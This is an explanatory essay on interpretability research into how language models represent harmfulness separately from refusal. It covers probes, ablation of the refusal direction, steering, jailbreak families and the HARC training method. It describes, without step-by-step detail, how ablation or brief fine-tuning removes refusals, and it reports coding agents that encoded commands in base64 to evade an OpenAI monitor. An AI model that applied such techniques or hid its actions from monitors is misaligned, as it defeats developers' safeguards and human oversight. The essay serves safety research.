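# Does a model need to represent harm in order to recognize and refuse it?

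## Knowing about harm, recognizing it and refusing it

A large language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. That text includes chemistry textbooks, crime reports and security manuals, so the model learns some of the facts and procedures behind serious harms. Developers then train it further to refuse requests for help with such harms, but these refusals are easy to get around. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists some ways to do so, such as training the model on a handful of harmful examples, or writing the first few compliant words of its answer so that it continues from there.

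Developers have therefore also tried to remove the knowledge itself. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described using a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to find potentially harmful information, such as material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and remove it from the training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a similar statement from OpenAI about hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) lists such filtering among the most common safeguards for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

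The same companies also want models that are good at spotting harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes systems such as Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers, which label users' requests and a model's answers. OpenAI also uses models to monitor other models. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI researcher reported in March 2026 that the company was checking 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misconduct, mainly with its most powerful model of the time. The more severe cases went to a human within 30 minutes.

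A developer may not be able to remove a model's harmful knowledge and keep its ability to recognize harm. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue, without an experiment, that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses can leave blind spots. For example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to notice one in a new setting. Orgad and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that safety systems ideally need models that understand harm but cannot produce it. They think their pruning experiments, in which they set a small set of a model's parameters to zero, suggest that such models are feasible in principle. The pruning removed the ability to write harmful answers and left recognition largely intact. But it also left much of the underlying knowledge in place, so it doesn't address Barez and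 colleagues' concern about removing that knowledge.

### One request, five abilities

Much of the confusion comes from using "the model knows it's harmful" to mean several different things. Suppose someone asks an assistant where in a shared living room to hide a small camera from a flatmate.

*Harmful know-how* is what the model would need to know to give a good answer, such as how small cameras get, what power they need, and which objects in a room nobody looks at closely. The model need not have read a guide to covert filming. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which consists of particular facts, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines facts from different places. Here, combining a few harmless facts about lenses and houseplants would be enough.

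A *harmfulness representation* is an internal signal that marks a request as harmful. It is a pattern in the numbers the model computes. A model could have this signal without containing any information about cameras.

*Detection* means correctly judging whether a request is harmful. Researchers usually test it by asking the model whether a request is harmful and comparing its answer with a human label. For some requests that label is uncertain, because whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking and why. A person who suspects a carer of hitting an elderly parent might ask about the camera in nearly the same words as someone who means harm. Wybitul calls such requests the grey zone and gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. No internal signal can recover facts about the asker that the text leaves out.

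*Critique* means explaining why the request is harmful. In this case, the flatmate has not agreed to be filmed, the filming will happen at home, and the person with the footage can do what they like with it.

*Refusal* means declining to help. Its usual opposite is harmful compliance, which means giving a usable answer to a harmful request, but some replies are neither. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses separate labels for answers that collapse into repetition and answers too unclear to judge, so its refusal and compliance rates don't have to add up to one.

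### How refusal and recognition come apart

The camera request resembles an item from a real test. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a few seconds of first-person video, as smart glasses might record it. They checked whether each model refused, and separately asked it what the user wanted to do, whether harm could follow, and if so to whom, how and with what result. A second model graded the replies against reference answers. A request counted as understood if the model correctly named the intended action and scored at least three out of five for its answers about the harm.

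The models responded in four different ways to one request about secretly recording another person. Muse Spark refused and suggested asking for consent. Baichuan also refused, but judged the request harmless when asked about it. Gemini identified the intent, the victim and the loss of privacy, but then recommended hiding places, including "among the potted plants". Qwen2.5-Omni helped and also failed the questions about harm.

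Over the whole set, five of the nine models that Han and colleagues tested this way came out as follows, in per cent of all requests:

| Model | Refused, understood | Refused, not understood | Answered, understood | Answered, not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 15.6 | 17.7 | 36.7 |
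| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1 | 26.7 | 12.8 | 53.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 64.5 |

Models refuse more often when they understand the request. Han and colleagues found that the nine models together refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Baichuan showed almost no difference, refusing about 36% of the requests it understood and 33% of those it didn't, according to the figures in the table.

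The test of understanding is strict. A model can fail it by naming the wrong victim, even if it recognizes that the request is harmful, so some of the refusals in the second column may come from models that detected the harm but explained it poorly. Baichuan's answer about the hidden camera is clearer evidence, because the model denied that there was any harm. But all of this evidence comes from models' answers, and a model might have an internal signal of harm that its answers don't reflect.

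A model can refuse requests, or appear safe, without recognizing harm. The crudest way is to refuse everything. A model can also learn to refuse certain topics. Barez and colleagues describe a training method that pairs sensitive questions with a fixed reply such as "I don't know", after which the model gives that reply whenever the subject comes up. The model learns which topics get the reply, but the method doesn't require it to learn why. A model can also appear safe because it lacks knowledge. If it doesn't know where to hide a camera, it gives useless advice, and a test that measures only harmful compliance will score it as safe. Orgad and colleagues use a grader, StrongREJECT, that gives low marks to an answer that goes along with the request but contains nothing anyone could act on. This is sensible for measuring danger, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the model declined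 or tried to help without knowing how. Recognition and refusal may also be separate inside models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model may internally treat an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

Recognition without refusal is at least as common. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored models on how well they identified a harm and how much harmful guidance they gave. Models scored high on the first and middling or high on the second in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. Models can say that surveillance is wrong and still design a surveillance system, so the ability to say that trafficking is wrong can't be all that stops them from helping traffickers.

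Models can also refuse without criticizing the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason, and that the same was true of most refusals by two Llama models. These results describe only what the models wrote, and the models might well have been able to give a reason if asked. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* separates harmful answers that acknowledge the harm from those that don't, and warns that this label records only the acknowledgement and implies nothing about whether the model internally recognized the harm.

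### Three questions in one

Whether a model needs to represent harm depends on what it needs the representation for.

Refusal in general doesn't require representing harm, since a program that declines every request represents nothing. Selective refusal is the more interesting case. When a model refuses the camera request but helps to place a houseplant, its decision may depend on a signal for harm or on something simpler, such as the word "hide".

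It seems nearly impossible to detect harm without some representation of it, because a system that reliably gives different verdicts on harmful and harmless requests must at some point compute a quantity that differs between them. It is still unclear how well that quantity tracks harm, whether refusal uses the same quantity, and how much know-how a model needs to compute it. The quantity may track alarming vocabulary, for example, and miss a harmful request that is politely worded.

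Monitoring other models is harder than recognizing or refusing a harmful request, because the monitor has to find misconduct in a long record of actions, without a request that states its purpose. For example, OpenAI's monitor caught agents encoding their commands in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, to evade monitoring. To flag this, a monitor presumably needs knowledge of base64 and of why an agent might use it there. This is an easy case because base64 is common knowledge among programmers. If the sign of misconduct were an unusual reagent in a long laboratory protocol, a developer might have filtered out the knowledge the monitor needed. So a model that detects harmful requests well still needs a separate test for monitoring.

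### Reading and changing a model's internal signals

Researchers study which of these abilities depend on which by looking at what happens inside a model and then interfering with it. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Each list is a vector, usually thousands of numbers long, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space can correspond to a property such as harmfulness, with harmful requests lying further along it than harmless ones.

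Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose the camera request produces the activations $a = (2, 1)$ and a question about where to put a houseplant produces $b = (0.8, -0.6)$. Let the harmfulness direction be $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. To find how far a point lies along $d$, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

$$a \cdot d = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2, \qquad b \cdot d = 0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.$$

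A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes this sum. Researchers train it on activations from many labelled examples to find the weights that best predict the label. Here, a probe with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a cut-off at 1 would classify both requests correctly.

*Ablation* takes the direction away. One subtracts from the activations the part that lies along $d$:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

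The camera request now has the same representation as the houseplant question, so later layers process the two identically. In a real model the two would still differ in thousands of other dimensions, some of which might carry the same information. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean setting some of a model's weights, its learned parameters, to zero.

*Steering* instead adds the direction. In the example, b + 2d = (2, 1), which gives the houseplant question the same activations as the camera request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added a refusal direction while models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them.

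### What a probe or an ablation can establish

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), two probes on the same layer of one model predicted two traits about equally well: caution about risk, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.795, and eagerness to use tools, with 0.792. Steering along the tool-use direction shifted the model's behaviour as intended. Steering along the risk direction only suppressed behaviour and never redirected it, although the risk probe predicted its trait at least as well.

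*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction causally inert if intervening on it has almost no effect, and dead weight if a probe still relies on it heavily. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looked for dead weight by splitting activations into many small features and comparing those the probe used with those the model's output was sensitive to. Ablating the features in both groups flipped the model's output far more often than ablating equally large sets of random or probe-only features. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. A probe could therefore separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even if the model's refusals didn't depend on the signal it reads.

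*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining the two methods, by reading a direction and then steering along it, is a stricter test than using either alone. But a null result from steering can be hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe identified without error whether a statement was true from a model's activations, yet small pushes along the probe's direction had no systematic effect on whether the model answered truthfully. The pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical size of the activations, and in one condition the model gave no truthful answers to begin with, so the rate could not have fallen. The model may not use the direction, or the pushes may have been too weak.

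Ablation is a more direct test of whether a model needs a representation in order to refuse. If a model stops refusing once researchers remove a direction, and removing a random direction of the same size does nothing, then the refusals depended on that direction. This shows that the direction was necessary, but not that it was sufficient. Orgad and colleagues make this point about their own pruning. Removing a small set of weights sharply reduces harmful answers, but keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest leaves a model that no longer works at all. Steering shows sufficiency in a limited sense, since adding the refusal direction was enough to produce refusals when the rest of the model was there to turn it into words.

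An ablation shows only what one model relies on, and a model trained differently might reach the same refusals by another route. No number of ablations could therefore prove that every model must represent harm to refuse selectively, though a single model that refused selectively without representing harm would disprove the claim. If removing a harmfulness direction changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.

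## The separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues stopped a range of open models from refusing by removing a single direction from the models' activations. To find the direction, they ran a model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, a method called *difference of means*. They also built the change into the weights, which permanently disabled refusal and had little effect on the model's other abilities.

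The effect is sometimes partial. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the experiment and reports that the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, while the model still refused no harmless requests.

Researchers often treated this direction as the model's concept of harm and used a request's position along it to predict whether the request was harmful. On that interpretation, recognizing harm and refusing it are the same thing inside the model, so removing either would remove the other.

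The experiment can't support a claim that strong because of how Arditi and colleagues found the direction. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful instructions and answers most harmless ones, so the two groups differ both in how harmful they are and in what the model is about to do. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's mixes these two differences. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

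### Harmful requests that a model accepts

Zhao and colleagues collected such requests for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They sorted plainly worded instructions into four types: harmful ones the model refused, harmful ones it accepted, harmless ones it accepted, and harmless ones it refused. Explaining where to hide the camera in the flatmate's living room counts as accepting a harmful instruction, while declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program counts as refusing a harmless one.

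Zhao and colleagues then looked at the model's activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because chat software adds a few fixed template tokens (words or pieces of words) after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at any token can reflect only the text up to that point. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request, so it could have judged the request at either one. They chose these two because they had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the closing template tokens were missing. The refusal seems to form at those tokens in some cases.

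At each position they averaged the activations for the refused harmful instructions, giving $\mu_{RH}$, and for the accepted harmless ones, giving $\mu_{AH}$. They could then place any other instruction, with activations $h$, by asking which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH}).$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive $s$ means the instruction is closer to the refused harmful group.

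If a position tracks harm, harmful instructions that the model accepts should have a high $s$ and harmless ones that it refuses should have a low $s$. If it tracks refusal, the pattern should be the reverse. Zhao and colleagues found the harm pattern at the last token of the instruction and the refusal pattern at the last token of the prompt. They also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both types of instruction fell on the side that fits harm in every model they tested.

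The model may only be sorting requests by vocabulary. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory report on the open model OLMo, reports that a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts very well even at initialization, before the model has learned anything. In that case the probe must be picking up differences in wording between the two sets. Models tend to refuse harmless requests because they sound bad, yet the refused harmless requests clustered with the harmless ones, which makes vocabulary a less likely explanation of the clustering. It remains a possible one, since a request can contain one alarming word and otherwise read like an ordinary question.

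Zhao and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that the last token of the prompt may also track harm, but incorrectly. Under this explanation, the model accepts a harmful instruction because it misclassifies it as harmless by that point, and the clusters there reflect the error. It would be slightly odd for a model to classify the instruction correctly at its end and incorrectly a few template tokens later, but clustering alone can't rule that out.

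### Two directions from the same contrast

To test this by intervention, they needed a direction for harmfulness. It is again a difference of means, taken at the last token of the instruction:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_{\text{inst}}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_{\text{inst}}(x),$$

where $h_{\text{inst}}(x)$ stands for the activations at that token when the model processes instruction $x$, and $|D|$ is the number of instructions in a group. The refusal direction comes from the last token of the whole prompt.

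The harmfulness and refusal directions overlap only slightly. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of around 0.1 between them in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In that model, the harmfulness signal separated harmful from harmless requests cleanly, with their averages five standard deviations apart. Both cosines are still larger than the 0.01 or so that is usual for two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

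Little overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions doesn't show that they have different functions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) points out that directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention, because later layers transform the activations nonlinearly and can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other. The paper also reports several refusal directions that work independently of one another, so referring to a single refusal direction is a simplification.

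Ordinary steering doesn't separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction either. Zhao and colleagues added each direction in turn while Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 processed harmless instructions, and either one made the models refuse. The harmfulness direction may lead the model to judge the request harmful and so refuse it, or it may be a second way to trigger refusal that has nothing to do with harm.

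### The reply inversion test

A stronger harmfulness signal and a stronger refusal signal normally lead to the same answer, but Zhao and colleagues designed a question for which they lead to opposite answers.

They put the instruction into a sentence about what the user wants, and then asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmful request, the correct answer is now an agreeable word of the kind with which models begin a compliant reply, and for a harmless request it is a word of denial. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

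| What the user wants | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that baking a cake could cause harm, and subtracting it makes the model answer that making a bomb could not cause harm. Adding the refusal direction generally does not change the model's original answer about the cake.

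The cake example on its own is weak evidence about refusal, because the model already answered "No" before steering, and steering that had no effect would give the same result. The bomb example is stronger evidence. If the refusal direction were the model's concept of harm, adding more of it to a request about a bomb should leave the answer at "Certainly". Instead, the answer changes to "No", the answer for a harmless request. The direction evidently affects the answer, but not in the way a concept of harm would.

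Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse when it is asked to carry out a request, and answer "Certainly" when it is asked whether the request is harmful. A direction that only made certain words more likely couldn't easily produce both responses. The obvious explanation is that the direction makes the model represent the request as more harmful, and the model then responds to the prompt accordingly.

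A commenter on the paper's online summary objected to the word "refusal", because a model that answers "No" to a question about harm hasn't refused to answer it. If steering along the refusal direction produces "No" where a real refusal would mean declining to answer, perhaps the direction doesn't control refusal.

The authors replied that the name describes what the direction usually does. Steering along it makes a model produce words of refusal, and the words depend on the context. In this test they had told the model to choose between two words, and "No" was the closest to a refusal. They thought that without this restriction the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No". They accepted that producing these words is shallower than deciding to decline, and said it would be interesting to find out whether models have any concept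 of declining beyond the words.

The commenter said that the objection didn't affect the main purpose of the test, and that seems right. The test shows that the refusal direction isn't a concept of harm, whether or not "No" counts as a refusal. But the objection does weaken the idea that the direction represents a decision to refuse. The direction may represent little more than a tendency towards negative and apologetic words.

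*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studies Google's Gemma 2 9B, which refuses requests for harmful content and also questions about itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains. Adding the difference between harmful and normal requests to the model's activations changed the wording of its refusals to questions about itself, though it still refused them. Words about content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 with random directions. The direction therefore affects wording, but the model may also have begun to treat a question about its system prompt as dangerous, and a word count can't show whether it did. The paper also found that removing internal features aligned with one kind of refusal mainly reduced refusals of that kind, which again suggests that refusal has more than one part.

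### How well the result holds up across models

Reblitz-Richardson reran reply inversion on two newer models, adding the harmfulness direction and counting how many answers changed to their opposite. This changed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result didn't hold in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with a random direction of the same size. In that test, the harmfulness direction changed no answers and, if anything, pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone.

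This result is weaker than the cake and bomb example might suggest. Even in the model where the test worked, two thirds of the answers stayed the same. An earlier attempt by Reblitz-Richardson found no effect, apparently because the steering strength was wrong. The Llama failure might have the same cause, or the harmfulness direction may affect Llama's stated judgement less than Qwen's. For now, there is better evidence that models store harmfulness and refusal separately than that steering can reliably change a model's judgement of harm.

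When a model refuses a request whose activations fall among those of harmless requests, it refuses without this signal of harm. But these refusals are mistakes, so they don't show whether a model without the signal could refuse the requests it should.

### Many kinds of harm, one kind of refusal

The harmfulness direction is an average over very different requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that it varies by risk category. Refusal directions were more alike across categories. This makes some sense, since fraud and weapons have little in common, but a model can refuse requests about either in the same words.

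*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* likewise found that the refusal directions for harmful requests were highly consistent across several kinds of task. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained a separate probe for each subcategory of harm and found that the resulting directions span a low-rank space, meaning that a few dimensions account for most of it. So each subcategory has its own direction, but these directions overlap enough to have a dominant one in common.

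Because of this variation, ablating the average direction to remove a model's sense of harm could leave much of the signal for a particular category in place. The variation also suggests that damage to the signal for one category, whether deliberate or accidental, needn't spread to the others, though none of these studies tested that.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference may explain *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one area makes it behave badly in many others. If fine-tuning mostly acts on a refusal signal shared by all categories of harm, then teaching a model to accept one kind of harmful request would weaken its refusals in every category. They leave this hypothesis for later work.

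### Training a model to comply

Fine-tuning can also separate the two signals. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, then checked where harmful instructions fell among the internal clusters. According to the paper's abstract, the training reversed the models' behaviour but had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness signal, so the models helped with requests they still represented as harmful.

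According to the project page, the internal refusal signal also changed little. If so, the training can't have worked by deleting either signal. It must have changed how the model uses them later in its processing, so that a signal that used to lead to a refusal no longer does. This would fit with how little of this training is needed, since it can leave most of what the model has learned about requests unchanged.

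Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) produce a similar pattern without any training. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

### Tying refusal to recognition

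If a model can recognize harm and still comply, one remedy is to train it so that recognizing harm leads it to refuse. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling).

They started by mapping how jailbreaks succeed. They treated harmfulness and refusal as the two axes of a plane and measured where successful jailbreak prompts fell on it. In Llama, an openly harmful request is high on both axes and a benign one is low on both. Three families of attack landed in three different places:

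- Prompts that give the model a persona to play left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal.
- Prompts that reword the request in innocent-sounding terms suppressed the harmfulness signal, which fell below its level for benign prompts, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Prompts that disguise the request as a programming task suppressed both signals and landed close to the benign prompts.

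Rewording attacks activated the refusal direction, but the model complied anyway, so a refusal signal at the end of the prompt isn't enough to produce a refusal. In Qwen, personas and rewording each left both the harmfulness and refusal signals at moderate to high levels. Chua and colleagues describe successful attacks as suppressing one signal or the other, which fits Llama better than Qwen.

They then studied the models as they wrote their answers, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens and computing new directions from these averages. The harmfulness direction was the average for harmful answers minus the average for benign ones, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. To get harmful answers, which the models wouldn't normally write, they ablated the original refusal direction.

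With persona and rewording attacks, the harmfulness signal came back strongly during the answer, even where it had been missing from the prompt. It came back more weakly with disguised programming tasks. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change course. "Recognizes" may be too strong, because by then the harmful text is part of the model's input and the signal may only reflect that text. Developers can use the signal in either case.

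These measurements also test how separate the two signals are. Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness and refusal directions from different tokens, so some of the difference between them could come from the position in the prompt. Over the answer, both directions come from the same tokens. Their cosine similarity was 0.27 at layer 27 of Llama, so they remained fairly distinct, but it was 0.69 in Qwen. Qwen's harmfulness direction during the answer was closer to its refusal direction during the answer than to its harmfulness direction from the prompt, where the cosine was 0.31. Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to five model families and report that the two signals separate during the answer in all of them, while the separation in the prompt varies and is clearest in Llama and Gemma. The Qwen figures suggest that the separation during the answer can be partial.

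### How the coupling works

The training measures how far a request activates each direction, as a cosine $p_{\text{harm}}$ at the end of the instruction and $p_{\text{ref}}$ at the end of the prompt. For a harmful request it penalizes the model whenever either value falls below a margin $m$, which is 0.5:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

If a persona prompt gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes up the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same kind of penalty applies to the directions from the answer. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to benign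 ones close to the original model's.

The formula has a separate term for each signal, so it doesn't make refusal depend on harmfulness. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. It builds up during training, as the model learns to raise both signals on the same inputs and the researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps. After training, the two directions were much better aligned in the targeted layers and in later layers.

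They compared HARC with the original model and five other safety methods. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded under four jailbreaks, and the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, both in per cent:

| Method | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful compliance | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
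| Original model | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| CAST | 35.5 | 28.3 | 58.9 | 12.6 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Circuit Breakers and RepBend change the activations that harmful inputs produce. CAST adds a refusal direction at inference time if certain conditions hold.

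RepBend lowers harmful compliance more than HARC alone on both models, but it makes them refuse nearly everything, including every harmless XSTest request in Qwen's case. HARC cuts harmful compliance by a factor of more than four and also reduces refusals of harmless XSTest requests. It barely changes the average score on tests of general ability. Adding DPO to HARC helped Llama considerably but made Qwen worse.

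The most useful comparison is with plain fine-tuning on refusals, which used the same training data. HARC had about half the harmful compliance on Qwen and far fewer mistaken refusals on both models. These gains seem to come from working on the two signals directly, though some of the drop in mistaken refusals could come from the term that keeps HARC's benign answers close to the original model's. Plain fine-tuning lacks that term, and Chua and colleagues didn't vary its strength.

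Someone with access to the weights can easily undo the link between the signals by fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples. HARC also can only strengthen a harmfulness signal that the model already has. Requests disguised as programming tasks produce almost no such signal, and HARC helped least with those, lowering compliance from 35% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, compliance fell below 1% under the other three attacks but only from 68.8% to 24.2% for the disguised programming tasks. The training would presumably help just as little on a subject for which a model had lost its harmfulness signal, for instance because a developer had removed the underlying knowledge.

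## What the refusal decision reads

When a model processes the request about hiding a camera from a flatmate, its activations encode the subject and tone as well as a signal for harm. They presumably also encode something about privacy and trust, since many models can explain those when asked. Any of this could influence the decision to refuse. If refusal depends on the model's wider moral understanding, damage to that understanding should also weaken refusal. If it depends on one narrow signal, the model could lose either its moral understanding or its ability to refuse and keep the other.

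In the paper that repeated the reply inversion test, Reblitz-Richardson also tried to find out which of these is true. Most of the experiments use OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes copies saved at many points during training.

### Moral content comes before refusal

Reblitz-Richardson found one direction for each of three collections of moral texts by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on morally loaded sentences and on neutral ones. A loaded sentence might describe a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, while a neutral one might describe a driver who slows down behind a cyclist. The three directions define a three-dimensional subspace of activation space, called the *moral subspace*.

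This subspace formed early in pretraining. Its cosine with its eventual form was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757. Later training did not rotate it further.

A pretrained model hasn't been trained to refuse, but its activations for harmful and harmless requests already differ at the token just before the answer. The cosine between that difference and the finished model's refusal direction was 0.155. Comparable random directions exceed 0.070 only 5% of the time, so the pretrained model contains a weak precursor of the refusal direction. But the precursor didn't develop into that direction. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, it converged to its final form while its cosine with the later refusal direction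 stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

The paper exaggerates the contrast by comparing 0.155 with 0.999. The 0.999 describes a change within pretraining, while the 0.155 compares the pretrained model with the finished one. For that second comparison, the figure for moral content is 0.757, still far above the 0.155 for refusal. Later training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism but kept most of the moral content from pretraining.

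The paper's term for this content, "moral comprehension", is generous. A linear probe distinguished loaded sentences from neutral ones with 100% accuracy at all 25 stages of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined. Because the probe succeeded at every stage, we can't tell from its accuracy whether the model grasps ethics or is only sensitive to certain words. The moral direction classified paraphrased stories (67.7%) about as well as the originals (66.7%), so memorized wording is an unlikely explanation, but vocabulary is still a possible one.

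### Swapping parts of two requests

The refusal mechanism might still use this older moral content, even though training produced the mechanism later. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.10 with the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. This shows that the model represents the two decisions differently, but it could still have used the same moral content to reach both.

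To test this, Reblitz-Richardson ran an interchange experiment. It uses pairs of requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for help embezzling from an employer and a request for help managing the employer's money honestly. The experiment works like this:

1. Run the model on both requests and record its activations.
2. Run it on one of them again, but replace the activations that feed into the decision with those from the other request. Measure how far this shifts the model along the refusal direction and along the direction for moral judgement.
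3. Repeat the replacement within a small slice of the moral content, leaving everything else alone. Start with the one direction along which moral and neutral sentences differ most, then widen the slice to 3, 8 and 16 directions.
4. Divide each partial shift by the full shift from step 2.

The result is a fraction for each width $k$:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift from swapping } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift from swapping everything}}.$$

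If $R(k)$ is 1, the slice contains everything in the request that moves the decision, and if it is 0, the slice contains nothing that does. OLMo-3 gave these values:

| Moral directions swapped | Moral judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions changes moral judgement further, but the effect on refusal levels off at three directions. Swapping the harmfulness direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal, an effect at least as large as that of swapping 16 moral directions. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to the harm signal but not to the rest of the moral content, which the model does use for moral judgement.

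In the first 23 pairs, swapping only the harmfulness direction shifted refusal by 0.0261, almost as much as the 0.0282 shift from swapping the three-dimensional moral subspace. After Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm signal from the moral subspace, swapping what remained still shifted refusal by 0.0133. That is less than the 0.0238 the experiment could reliably detect, so other moral content may or may not contribute slightly to refusal.

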